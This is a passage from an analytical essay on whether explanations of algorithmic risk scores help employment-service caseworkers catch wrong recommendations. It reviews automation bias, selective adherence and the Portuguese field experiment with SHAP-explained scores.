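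The Austrian model is simple enough to do this by hand. Maria's score of 58% corresponds to a sum of about 0.32, and the threshold of 66% to about 0.66, so she needs another 0.34 to reach group A. In the published example, being female lowers her sum by 0.14. Without that reduction she would score 61%, so a man with the same record would also be in group B, which a SHAP list would not have established. If restoring her two missing years adds 0.34 or more, the caseworker knows that the gap in the record decided her group.

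There are usually many counterfactuals, and somebody has to pick one. A degree might get a jobseeker into the programme, but so might moving to Stockholm or being ten years younger. Berman points out that what is feasible differs from person to person, and so doubts that counterfactuals about a jobseeker's circumstances belong in a formal letter. A counterfactual also describes how the model's score would change, which may differ from how the person's chances of finding work would change. If graduates have found work more easily in the past, adding a degree will raise the score, but they may have found work because of the same traits that led them to finish their degrees. Someone who spends three years on a course because of the letter is relying on an untested causal claim.

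What-if tools let users choose which input to change and see the new result. Berman calls such tools technically trivial to provide. He mainly has jobseekers in mind, but the tools would suit caseworkers at least as well, because caseworkers often know the correct value. A what-if tool would let Maria's caseworker test the effect of the missing years but would not show that they were missing, so it works best alongside a display of the values the model used.

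### Models that people can read

Agencies could also avoid the problem by using models that people can read in full. Denmark's employment service has used a decision tree with five variables. Anyone who is not confident of finding a job gets a predicted risk of 83%, whatever their other characteristics. For everyone else, the tree uses age, past employment and migration status. An immigrant from a non-Western country who is over 56 and expects to find work within six months might get 64%. The whole model fits on a flowchart, so anyone can follow the other branches to see what would have changed the result. Caseworkers don't need SHAP or LIME to explain the score, so they don't have to worry about whether those explanations are accurate.

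A readable model is no use if the agency keeps it secret. Poland's tool scored each answer to 24 questions from 0 to 8 and assigned people to one of three profiles based on the total. The addition was simple, but the scoring was not public.

The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. In the worked example above, being older and having been out of work for a while together raised the man's risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. A model that added the two effects to the average would have given him a risk of 55% instead of 70%. Complex models detect such combinations without anyone having to look for them. Small differences in accuracy also affect many people across a country. A model that is right 66% of the time makes 20 more mistakes per 1,000 people than one that is right 68% of the time, and those 20 people may care more about getting the right help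 than about being able to read the formula.

Analysts at the Swedish agency compared a plain linear model, which scored 66%, with the neural network, which scored 68%. A slightly more elaborate model, a small decision tree with six linear models attached, reached 74%. Berman takes this to show that the agency could have had a readable model without losing accuracy. The comparison may not be fair, though. The analysis that produced the 74% focused on the importance of time registered, which the neural network did not fully take into account, so the simpler model may have scored higher because it had better information.

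*Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison, because it tests all its models on the same Swiss records, with about a million cases from 2014 to 2019 and 57 inputs. The best readable model was an explainable boosting machine, which essentially draws a curve for each input and adds up the results, so a caseworker could look at a graph of how risk changes with age. It did nearly as well as the best black-box models, whose workings people can't follow. Räz agrees with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that explanations added to a black box afterwards can mislead, but he rejects her claim that the trade-off between readability and accuracy is a myth, because he found a small gap. The kind of readable model also matters. In an earlier Swiss thesis that he cites, some rule-based models did no better on the same data than ordinary logistic regression.

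For employment services, then, accuracy is a fairly weak reason to prefer a black box. An interpretable model is only slightly less accurate, and its explanations are correct by construction. Berman sketches what they might look like in Sweden, where a score for need of support could include minus 3 points for a good local job market, plus 5 for a long spell of unemployment, and plus 2 for wanting part-time work. A caseworker can check each of these against the record and see whether it raised or lowered the score.

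A stronger objection is that some readable models are much harder to read than others. Anyone can read a tree with five variables, but fifty-seven curves would take an analyst an afternoon. A caseworker with ten minutes would probably need a shortened list, which again leaves things out. Räz found that a model with fewer inputs lost little performance, so agencies have some room to simplify. Readable models also share some faults with feature attributions. Their weights depend on which related inputs the developer included, and people can mistake those weights for causes.

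Readable models also show uncomfortable choices. Austrians could object to the weight for being female only because they could see it, and anyone who reads the Danish tree can see that migration status counts against people. An agency might understandably prefer a neural network that has learned the same patterns but doesn't display them, and that gives everyone else a reason to want the readable model.

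Even a fully readable model can't show private information such as Maria's promised job. A caseworker who looks only at the explanation could confirm that every item is correct and still miss the fact that makes the score wrong.

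## Automation bias, selective adherence and ignoring the score

A caseworker who learns something that shows a score is wrong must still be willing to act on it. This is premise 3, and it depends partly on how caseworkers treat scores, with or without an explanation. Some may show automation bias, following a machine's output even when other information shows that it is wrong. Others may show selective adherence, following the output more readily when it matches what they already believe. Caseworkers can also ignore the score altogether.

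### Why agreement is hard to interpret

Suppose Yusuf, a 52-year-old warehouse worker, registers in Graz and the model puts him in group C. He has just finished a forklift course, which isn't in his record and would normally justify moving him to group B. He brings the certificate to the meeting, but the caseworker still records C.

| Why the caseworker records C | Pattern | What would reveal it |
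|---|---|---|
| Assumes the computer must be right | Automation bias | What the caseworker would have decided without the recommendation |
| Expects little of people with Yusuf's background, and would have moved Thomas, who has the same record and certificate, to B | Selective adherence | Decisions about similar jobseekers with other backgrounds |
| Never looked at the recommendation and wasn't impressed by Yusuf | Ignoring the score | A log of who opened the recommendation |
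| Knows that no warehouse nearby is hiring forklift drivers | Careful judgement | The caseworker's notes |

When a caseworker chooses the option the model recommended, the agency's records don't show whether the recommendation influenced the choice. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence of automation bias. If caseworkers would have reached the model's answer in 80 out of 100 cases without seeing it, and agree with it in 85 after seeing it, the recommendation has added only about five agreements. Those five are automation bias only if the caseworkers had good evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

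Researchers sometimes measure automation bias by how often people agree with the AI, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) does in an experiment on parole decisions. This measure counts people as biased even when they accept good advice. A better test is to give people advice that conflicts with other evidence, or to compare them with a group that never sees the advice.

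### Deference to the machine

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation and medicine. People who work with automated aids sometimes act on bad advice, and sometimes overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an employment office, the second error would be failing to notice that an unflagged jobseeker needs help. Psychologists have attributed both errors to a belief that the machine knows better and a reluctance to do demanding mental work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the same bias with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

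Pilots, however, have spent years using equipment that is nearly always right, whereas caseworkers use models that are often wrong, and for judgements they think they are good at making themselves. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three experiments in the Netherlands testing whether automation bias carries over to public administration. Participants played school board members who had to let go one of three teachers on trial contracts. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the score and the other half that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to follow the score or the evaluation.

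The first two experiments, in early 2020, had 1,509 participants from the general public. When the score came from an algorithm, 11.1% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 10.5% when it came from consultants. If the consultants' figure is right, the true figure for the algorithm could be from about 8% to 15%, allowing for sampling error, so a small preference for algorithms is possible but a large one is unlikely.

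The third experiment, in February 2021, tested 1,345 civil servants. They trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%). The Dutch government had resigned a month earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk and officials wrongly accused many families of fraud. Among civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could easily be due to chance.

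These experiments show that people don't defer to a machine more than to a human expert, but not whether they give such advice the right weight. Participants had read that the score was 95% accurate, yet more than three-quarters followed the written evaluation. If the score was that accurate, many of them were arguably wrong to do so.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay a loan. The professionals earned more if an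 applicant they chose had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" model without those two inputs. (The advice came with a grade for each characteristic, so this was not a test of a bare score.)

Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was not automation bias but algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when the algorithm is known to be better. This fits the Dutch result that people don't simply follow the machine's recommendations.

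Less reassuringly, the professionals followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory model favoured men. So people can underuse a model and still pick up its bias. The Centre's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for going beyond human checks on AI suggestions.

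### Following advice that fits

In the second and third Dutch experiments, the teacher with the lowest score sometimes had a typically Dutch surname and sometimes El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. The table shows the share of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed her.

| | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| General public, score from an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
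| General public, score from consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, score from an algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, score from consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Taking both kinds of advice together, 12.3% of the public dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% the teacher with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc read this as selective adherence to human and algorithmic advice alike. The evidence is thin, particularly for algorithms. The result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.042, or 0.083 two-sided), and nearly all of the gap comes from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. With an algorithm, the gap was one percentage point. (The difference between the two gaps could itself be chance, so it would also be wrong to conclude that algorithms make people less prejudiced.)

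Civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. They also consider that people answering a survey from a government-linked panel may have given the answers they thought they should.

Real decisions provide better evidence. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. Stevenson's 2018 study, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite, found that judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants.

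A score may also confirm a professional belief. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios each. In each scenario, officers had to choose one of two places to intercept a fleeing suspect, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. Interviews with other officers had shown which place police would normally favour. For example, they would expect robbers to head for the motorway after raiding a cash machine.

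Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched police intuition, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow advice that confirms what they already think, but the evidence that they follow it is weaker. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, so a difference of 0.4 points would raise the odds by only about 10%.

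Trusting advice more when it matches your own view can also be reasonable. Suppose that a caseworker and a model are each right 70% of the time about whether someone needs early help, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 49 cases out of 100, and both will be wrong in 9. They are therefore right 84% of the time when they agree (49 cases out of 58), while each is right only half the time when they disagree.

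The nine cases in which both are wrong are the problem for oversight, because the caseworker has no reason to look again. In practice there will probably be more than nine. A model trained on a labour market that discriminates against people like Yusuf may give him a low score, and a caseworker who has watched the same labour market for years may expect a low score. Selective adherence is worst here, because the caseworker takes the score as independent confirmation of their belief when both come from much the same source.

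In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices, but no more with a model than without one. This supports the view that prejudice persists when a model is introduced, but not the stronger claim that the model increases its influence.

### Caseworkers who don't look

The best evidence from an employment service suggests that caseworkers ignore algorithmic predictions. In 2005, Switzerland tested a tool that predicted how many months of stable work each jobseeker would have over the next year after each kind of support programme. In one example, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 after computer training and 2.7 after a job-search course. The tool showed the best options in green and the worst in red. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes the trial,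 which randomly gave about half the regular caseworkers in 21 offices access to the predictions and left all the caseworkers free to choose as they liked.

Caseworkers with access looked at the predictions for only 37% of their jobseekers, and 21 caseworkers (15%) never looked at any. Hardly anyone in Geneva used the tool. Outside Geneva, the programme that caseworkers chose matched the tool's top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers. The match was also 12% in the control group, for whose jobseekers Behncke and colleagues had calculated predictions without showing them to anyone. When any option that the tool rated among the best counted as a match, the rate was 29% in both groups. The tool had made no measurable difference, but an agency without a control group might have concluded that caseworkers were taking its advice nearly a third of the time.

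Caseworkers' failure to open the website was only part of the problem. Looking at a jobseeker's predictions also had an estimated effect of close to zero on whether the caseworker followed them. Behncke and colleagues rule out that caseworkers were already making the same choices as the tool, because the caseworkers' choices were very different from the tool's. They suggest that caseworkers trusted their own experience more, or saw the tool as a threat to their independence. Similar fears had helped to stop a Canadian system before it was used in the field.

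Some caseworkers also had different aims. In a survey of Swiss caseworkers, about 40% said their main goal for low-skilled jobseekers was to improve the person's situation. Only 25% said it was a quick return to work, which Swiss law emphasises and which was closer to what the tool measured. Those who put the person's situation first may have ignored the tool because they disagreed with the policy, like caseworkers who move someone to a better-funded group out of kindness.

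It isn't known whether the jobseekers lost anything, because the tool didn't change the choices and the pilot therefore couldn't test whether its recommendations were better. They might have been, since earlier Swiss research had found that caseworkers chose programmes no more successfully than random allocation would have. Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers to comply during pilots. That would make it possible to evaluate the tool, but it would also give them a reason to accept recommendations they know are wrong.

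### What makes each pattern likelier

Wanting to save effort can lead to automation bias or to neglect, depending on which takes less work. The Swiss caseworkers had to log in to a separate website to see a prediction, and nothing happened if they didn't. Austria's planned system would have shown caseworkers the recommendation and required them to explain any override. The same busy person might ignore the Swiss tool and accept whatever the Austrian one recommended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trial in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Workload probably matters for the same reason. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance.

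The effect of experience is less clear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials who use a reliable algorithm for years may come to defer to it, as pilots do with autopilots. But some evidence so far suggests that the influence of scores fades. Kentucky's judges released more defendants when the scores became compulsory, but most of the effect disappeared within a few years. Swiss caseworkers looked at the predictions less often as the pilot project went on. Neither system was nearly as reliable as an autopilot, so this doesn't refute their expectation.

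Being answerable for a decision seems to reduce automation bias, according to research that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites. But the opposite can happen if people feel that the machine is in charge and will take the blame. Blame can also make people avoid a model, as it may have done among Dutch civil servants after the scandal. An official who remembers that scandal has a strong reason not to be caught following a bad algorithm, and a weaker reason to check whether this particular recommendation is bad. (Managers can also make disagreement costly, which is a problem for premise 4.)

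None of the main experiments here varied whether people saw the advice before or after forming their own view. Caseworkers who see the score first might not ask the questions that would have shown it to be wrong. An agency could ask them to record their own estimate first, which would also show what they would have decided alone. But people who have committed themselves to an answer might dismiss any score that contradicts it. Much depends on the individual and the task, and *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) includes both in its model of reliance on AI in law enforcement. An agency would therefore do well to try both orders with its own staff.

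### Vignettes and real casework

Most of these results come from vignettes, short invented cases in which nobody loses a job or a training place. Caseworkers make similar decisions all day about people they have met, and may pay less attention to each one than a volunteer pays to a survey. Vignettes may therefore understate automation bias.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments with explained AI, counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. People may not check advice when the answer doesn't matter to them.

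This is a good reason not to apply results from online workers to caseworkers, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. The school-board experiments put the score and the contrary evidence side by side in one table, whereas Yusuf's caseworker might learn about the forklift course only by asking what he has been doing lately. Automation bias includes failing to look for such evidence, and an experiment that supplies the evidence can't measure that failure. The benefits scandal is a warning, because tax officials checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask families for more information, yet the Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

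Records of real casework avoid the artificial setting but are again hard to interpret. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish employment service in 2022, when the service was still using its neural network. The caseworkers didn't follow the network blindly. Although the agency strongly advised them not to reject a recommendation of job-search assistance, they recorded reasons for doing so 3,161 times.

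The model also recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their chances of finding work justified, and caseworkers narrowed the gap by giving more places to people born in Sweden. Premise 3 would hold if caseworkers did this because of what they had learned about individual jobseekers. But the same pattern could arise if they were more willing to help people like themselves.

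## The Portuguese field experiment with explained risk scores

Every caseworker in the Swedish records saw the listed factors, so the records can't show whether those factors helped caseworkers decide which recommendations to reject. Testing premise 2, that an explanation helps the caseworker tell wrong scores from right ones, requires a comparison group that sees the same scores without explanations. Researchers set up such a comparison in Portugal, in what seems to be the only field experiment of its kind in an employment service.

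### The experiment

Portugal's employment service, the IEFP, sorts jobseekers into low, medium and high risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers then assign them to support such as retraining or job-search training, as Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) describe in *Think About the Stakeholders First!* From October 2019 to June 2020, researchers tested a new model in six of the service's job centres. At three centres, chosen at random, 79 caseworkers saw each score with an explanation, while the 77 at the other three saw only the score.

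The model was built with XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. It had 95 inputs, 89 about the jobseeker and six about the job centre. When a jobseeker registered, the caseworker ran the model and saw a probability of long-term unemployment and a label of low, medium or high risk. The explained group also saw six factors chosen by SHAP, which divides a score among its inputs. These were the six that raised the score most for a high-risk label, the six that lowered it most for a low-risk label, and three of each for a medium-risk label.

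The caseworker could keep or replace the label, and then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had been out of work for a year.

This explanation was better than the Swedish one in that it showed caseworkers whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. But the list for a high-risk jobseeker contained only reasons for the label, so a caseworker who doubted the label could not see from the screen what counted against it.

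Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, found that, on average, explanations slightly increased caseworkers' confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. This counts against premise 2, although explanations may have helped in some cases and done harm in others.

### Confidence and familiar reasons

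In 2022 Wan and colleagues used the same experiment to test whether caseworkers felt surer when the listed factors matched their own beliefs. They inferred those beliefs by finding which characteristics best predicted the caseworkers' final label of low, medium or high. They found seven, including age, previous long-term unemployment and receiving a social integration subsidy. They then counted how many of the six SHAP factors were among the seven. For the group without explanations, they did the same count with the factors that the screen would have listed.

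The table gives average confidence, worked out from their regression.

| Factors matching caseworkers' beliefs | Score only | Score and explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |

The gap between the two differences is 0.284 points, which Wan and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. Caseworkers see their own view of unemployment reflected in the explanation and become more confident in the assessment, although the match doesn't show that the assessment is right. If two jobseekers have equally high scores, the one whose explanation looks more familiar to the caseworker might get the training place.

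But nearly all of the gap comes from the top row. Compared with seeing no reasons, seeing unfamiliar reasons lowered confidence by a quarter of a point, while familiar ones hardly raised it. Lists with no matches also seem to have been rare, judging by their much less precise estimates. When Wan and colleagues compared four or more matches with two or fewer, the difference shrank to 0.028 points, too small to matter in practice.

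It is also doubtful that the seven characteristics reflect the caseworkers' own beliefs. Caseworkers assessed risk after seeing the model's assessment, so their final labels partly repeat it. For example, receiving the social integration subsidy was the strongest predictor of a final high-risk label, but when caseworkers departed from the model on recipients, they tended to assign a lower risk. The association between the subsidy and high risk may therefore have come mostly from the model.

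Wan and colleagues partly addressed this problem with another measure, based on the characteristics that led caseworkers to override the model. Two or more matches were associated with a relative gain in confidence of 0.27 points when caseworkers raised the risk and 0.10 points when they lowered it. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a single way of measuring belief, but none of these results shows that anyone made a worse decision.

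### When a degree was on the list

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2023) later provided evidence on decisions in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*. To find a factor on which caseworkers disagreed with the model, they used the group without explanations to identify which characteristics were associated with a high-risk prediction and which led caseworkers to override the model's prediction. College education was the only clear conflict. With other characteristics held constant, the model assigned graduates a higher risk, but caseworkers tended to lower it.

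They then analysed 5,728 high-risk predictions. A final assessment counted as accurate if the caseworker kept the high-risk label and the person became long-term unemployed, or lowered it and the person did not. Where college education wasn't among the six factors, caseworkers with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than caseworkers without. Where it was, they lost a further 10.4 points, or about 14 in all. (These comparisons hold the risk score and the calendar quarter constant.)

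This doesn't contradict the negligible overall effect, because most jobseekers weren't rated high-risk. Losses among those who were could easily disappear in the average.

Wan and colleagues also estimated a version that separates labels the caseworker kept from labels the caseworker overrode. In this version, the effect of explanations is the sum of several coefficients. For an overridden label with college education on the list, there are four: −0.024 for having explanations, −0.049 for having them with the degree listed, +0.047 for having them and overriding, and −0.166 for all three together. They add up to −0.192, so the explained group was about 19 percentage points less accurate in these cases. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

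| High-risk label | Effect of explanations on accuracy (points) | Effect on confidence (1 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, degree not listed | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| Kept, degree listed | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| Overridden, degree not listed | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| Overridden, degree listed | −19.2 | −0.06 |

The second row is worrying for oversight. Caseworkers who saw the degree on the list and kept the label were more confident than colleagues who saw no explanations and, if anything, were right less often.

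These figures also allow a more direct check on premise 2. If caseworkers can tell right labels from wrong ones, the high-risk labels they keep should come true more often than the ones they override, and a helpful explanation should widen that gap. Overriding a high-risk label is right exactly when the label is wrong, so the change in the gap is the sum of the changes in accuracy for kept labels and for overrides. Where the degree wasn't listed, the sum is −2.4 + 2.3, or practically zero. Where it was listed, the sum is −7.3 − 19.2, or about −27 points. So explanations made caseworkers no better at telling right labels from wrong ones in ordinary cases, and apparently much worse when the list contained the disputed factor.

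### Why a disputed factor might do harm

Suppose that Inês, a 57-year-old with a degree, registers after leaving her job by mutual agreement, and the model rates her high-risk. The six factors include her age, the way she left her job and her college education. Her caseworker thinks it absurd to count a degree against anyone and lowers the label to medium. But the caseworker might have agreed that her age and the way she left her job put her at high risk.

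Wan and colleagues propose roughly this mechanism. An explanation draws the caseworker's attention to the factor that clashes with their beliefs, and away from everything else that matters. The caseworker then gives that factor too much weight and also spends mental effort dealing with the conflict. A caseworker who sees only a score has no specific factor to dispute and has to think about Inês as a whole.

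This account is plausible and one result supports it, though the experiment didn't measure what caseworkers paid attention to. Among caseworkers without explanations, overrides were about 27 points more accurate when the degree would have been on the list than when it wouldn't. Among those with explanations, the advantage was only about 5 points. When nobody pointed out the degree, caseworkers who lowered the risk for graduates seem to have known something useful about which ones would find work, rather than simply being prejudiced in favour of degrees. The list may have led caseworkers to use that knowledge less.

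Otherwise, overrides of high-risk labels were probably wrong more often than right. In the group without explanations, where the degree wasn't a main factor, overrides were right 43 points less often than kept labels with similar scores. For more than half of those overrides to be right, kept labels would have to have been right over 93% of the time, which is hard to believe. For graduates, that threshold is about 66%, so those overrides may well have done more good than harm.

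### Six job centres

The experiment's main weakness is that it included 156 caseworkers and thousands of jobseekers, but the researchers randomised only six job centres. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres from six. Even if explanations had no effect, there would therefore be a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the three centres that make explanations look most harmful. An analysis that fully accounted for this could not produce a one-sided *p*-value below 0.05 or a two-sided one below 0.10.

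The published tests give much stronger results because they treat jobseekers as the units of analysis. On that basis, the 10.4-point loss has a margin of error of about six points and a *p*-value below 0.001. The true uncertainty is probably larger. One centre accounted for about 62% of registrations in the group without explanations, so much of the comparison is between three offices and one large one.

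If caseworkers in one town's office are more accurate with all their jobseekers, this affects the 3.5-point estimate but cancels out of the 10.4-point one, which compares graduates with other jobseekers within each group. The effect on confidence grew as the difference in matching factors grew, and Wan and colleagues think it highly unlikely that differences between offices would produce that pattern.

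This argument is weaker than it sounds, because offices may differ in how they handle particular kinds of jobseeker, as well as in overall accuracy or confidence. A caseworker in a university town, for example, meets many more graduates than one in a fishing port. Such a difference would not cancel out, and it could grow with the number of matching factors, because lists with many matches belong to different jobseekers from lists with few. The two groups of caseworkers were similar in age, education, gender and length of service, but differed in how many jobseekers they saw each month.

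Accuracy fell both when caseworkers kept the label and when they overrode it, which is some evidence against one version of this worry. If graduates near the explained offices had stayed unemployed more often, the kept labels would have come true more often, and only the overrides would have looked worse. But the fall for kept labels is small enough that it could be chance.

### Which cases the caseworkers overrode

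The 19-point figure compares the two groups' overrides, but explanations may have changed which labels caseworkers overrode. Suppose that caseworkers without explanations override 20 out of 100 high-risk labels for graduates and are right in 12 cases, or 60%. With explanations, they override the same 20, plus another 20 because seeing the degree on the list annoys them, and are right about only 4 of the extra ones. Their accuracy on overrides falls to 16 out of 40, or 40%, even though they judged the original 20 cases exactly as well as before.

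In this example, explanations still do harm, because the caseworkers changed 16 correct labels and fixed only 4 wrong ones. But the harm comes from overriding too often rather than from judging each case less well, and the two problems need different remedies. Something similar may have happened in Portugal. Where the degree wasn't listed, explanations changed accuracy by −2.4 points for kept labels and +2.3 points for overridden ones. If caseworkers with and without explanations had overridden equally often, the overall change should have fallen between those figures, but the estimate was −3.5. More frequent overrides in the explained group would account for this, though so might chance.

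The 14-point loss is safer, because it covers all high-risk labels with the degree listed, whatever the caseworker then did with them.

### One factor and a pandemic

The 2023 results about conflicting beliefs all rest on one characteristic, college education. Wan and colleagues identified it by searching the data from the same experiment. They found the conflict among caseworkers who saw no explanations, then used that same group as the comparison group for measuring its effect. This was not circular, because the search didn't use the accuracy of the decisions. But with only one disputed factor, nobody can separate the effect of seeing a reason one disagrees with from the effect of seeing anything about a degree. A second disputed factor, such as a type of occupation, would have helped a lot.

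The pandemic also affected the outcomes, since anyone who registered in October 2019 or later spent at least part of the following twelve months in it. High-risk labels from the first half of 2020 led to accurate final assessments about eight points more often than those from late 2019, which is consistent with more people staying out of work. A caseworker who lowered a graduate's risk in November 2019 may have made the right decision given what was known then, but the records would still count it as a mistake if the graduate stayed out of work. Good and bad luck normally cancel out over many jobseekers, but the pandemic made it harder for jobseekers in general to find work. This would not bias the comparison if it affected both groups equally. It would make explanations look worse than they were if the group that received them lowered more labels, or if the pandemic did more damage to the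 local economies around that group's three offices.

The agency's rules still required caseworkers in both groups to look at an older model's assessment as well. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding reasons to one of two predictions, which might differ from the effect of adding them when caseworkers see only one prediction.

These doubts weaken the finding that explanations did harm more than the finding that they didn't help. A large benefit should have shown up in the overall results or among the high-risk labels, and it appeared in neither. The evidence of harm justifies suspicion about disputed factors, but it is too weak for an agency to plan around a loss of 10 or 19 points.

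### What might help

In the second paper, Wan and colleagues suggest training caseworkers in how the model works, including possible reasons why it links degrees to long-term unemployment. They also recommend giving caseworkers feedback on the accuracy of their assessments, which those in the experiment never received. The 2022 paper adds that agencies should discourage caseworkers from reading the factors as causes, and should audit the final decisions as well as the model.

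The experiment tested none of this. Feedback seems the most promising, but it takes at least a year to arrive and can mislead. If the caseworker keeps Inês's high-risk label and sends her on a course that leads to a job, the label will look wrong in the feedback. Before caseworkers can be trained, somebody must find out why graduates had a higher risk, which nobody can learn from the model.

An agency that leaves disputed factors off the screen could lose disagreements that oversight needs. Wan and colleagues point out that it can't know in advance whether a disagreement between caseworker and model will make decisions better or worse. When the screen gives "little recent employment" as a reason for Maria's score and she has just described two years in a shoe shop, the conflict reveals a mistake. That dispute is about a fact in her record, which a phone call could settle. The dispute over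 Inês's degree is about how graduates in general fare in the labour market, so talking to Inês won't resolve it. Explanations are probably more useful for disputes like Maria's, but the published results don't separate the two kinds.

### Later studies

Nobody appears to have published a replication by late 2026. The closest studies each differ from the experiment in an important way. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large fashion company that compared a model people could interpret with one they couldn't. MIT Sloan warns in a summary that people who can see how an algorithm works may think they understand it better than they do. That would fit the Portuguese caseworkers who became more confident without becoming more accurate.

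Experts may also cope with disagreement better than the results on graduates suggest. In a study of AI explanations for skin conditions, described by DHInsights, clinicians were much harder to persuade than lay people when an explanation didn't match their own judgement, and more likely to use it to examine their decision critically. But caseworkers can't check next year's labour market the way clinicians can re-examine a patient's skin.

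The most encouraging field result comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial in which an algorithm supported staff who decided which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the staff did not follow the predictions mechanically. The trial compared having an algorithm with not having one, so it provides little evidence about whether explaining the predictions would have helped further.

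An employment service could run a better test of premise 2 fairly cheaply. The software could decide at random, for each jobseeker, whether to show the reasons, so the same caseworker in the same office would handle both kinds of case. Caseworkers might apply what they learned from one jobseeker's reasons to jobseekers whose reasons were hidden, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. But the comparison would use thousands of random assignments instead of six.

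## When explanations help people catch wrong recommendations

In a few settings, explanations have helped people catch a machine's mistakes, probably because the explanations made its answers easier to check. They didn't help the Portuguese caseworkers tell right labels from wrong ones.

### Checking and solving

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the recommendation. Their clearest example is a maze. If a computer reports only that the maze has a way out, the user must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes much less work than solving the maze.

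A slightly different question can remove this advantage. If a maze has three exits and the computer identifies the nearest, a drawing of the route to that exit is of little use, because the user still has to find the other two routes to check the answer. Fok and Weld expect that drawing all three would help.

Suppose a model rates Dorota, who has an accounting degree, as high-risk. If the screen gives "no qualifications recorded" as a reason, a caseworker who knows about the degree sees the error at once. If the screen gives "age, postcode, time unemployed", the caseworker has nothing to dispute, as with Sweden's lists. To find out whether the score is wrong, they would have to judge Dorota's prospects from scratch, which they could have done without the list.

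Even the first explanation only makes an input easy to check. The model might still rate Dorota high-risk with her degree on record, so the caseworker also needs to rerun it. A false item is good evidence against a score, but a score is only weakly supported when the items are true, because the caseworker may have information that the model lacks.

Fok and Weld doubt that explanations help people check predictions of what someone will do, because no explanation can verify something that hasn't happened yet. A caseworker therefore can't use an explanation to check whether Dorota will find work, but could still use one to check whether her score is based on a false record.

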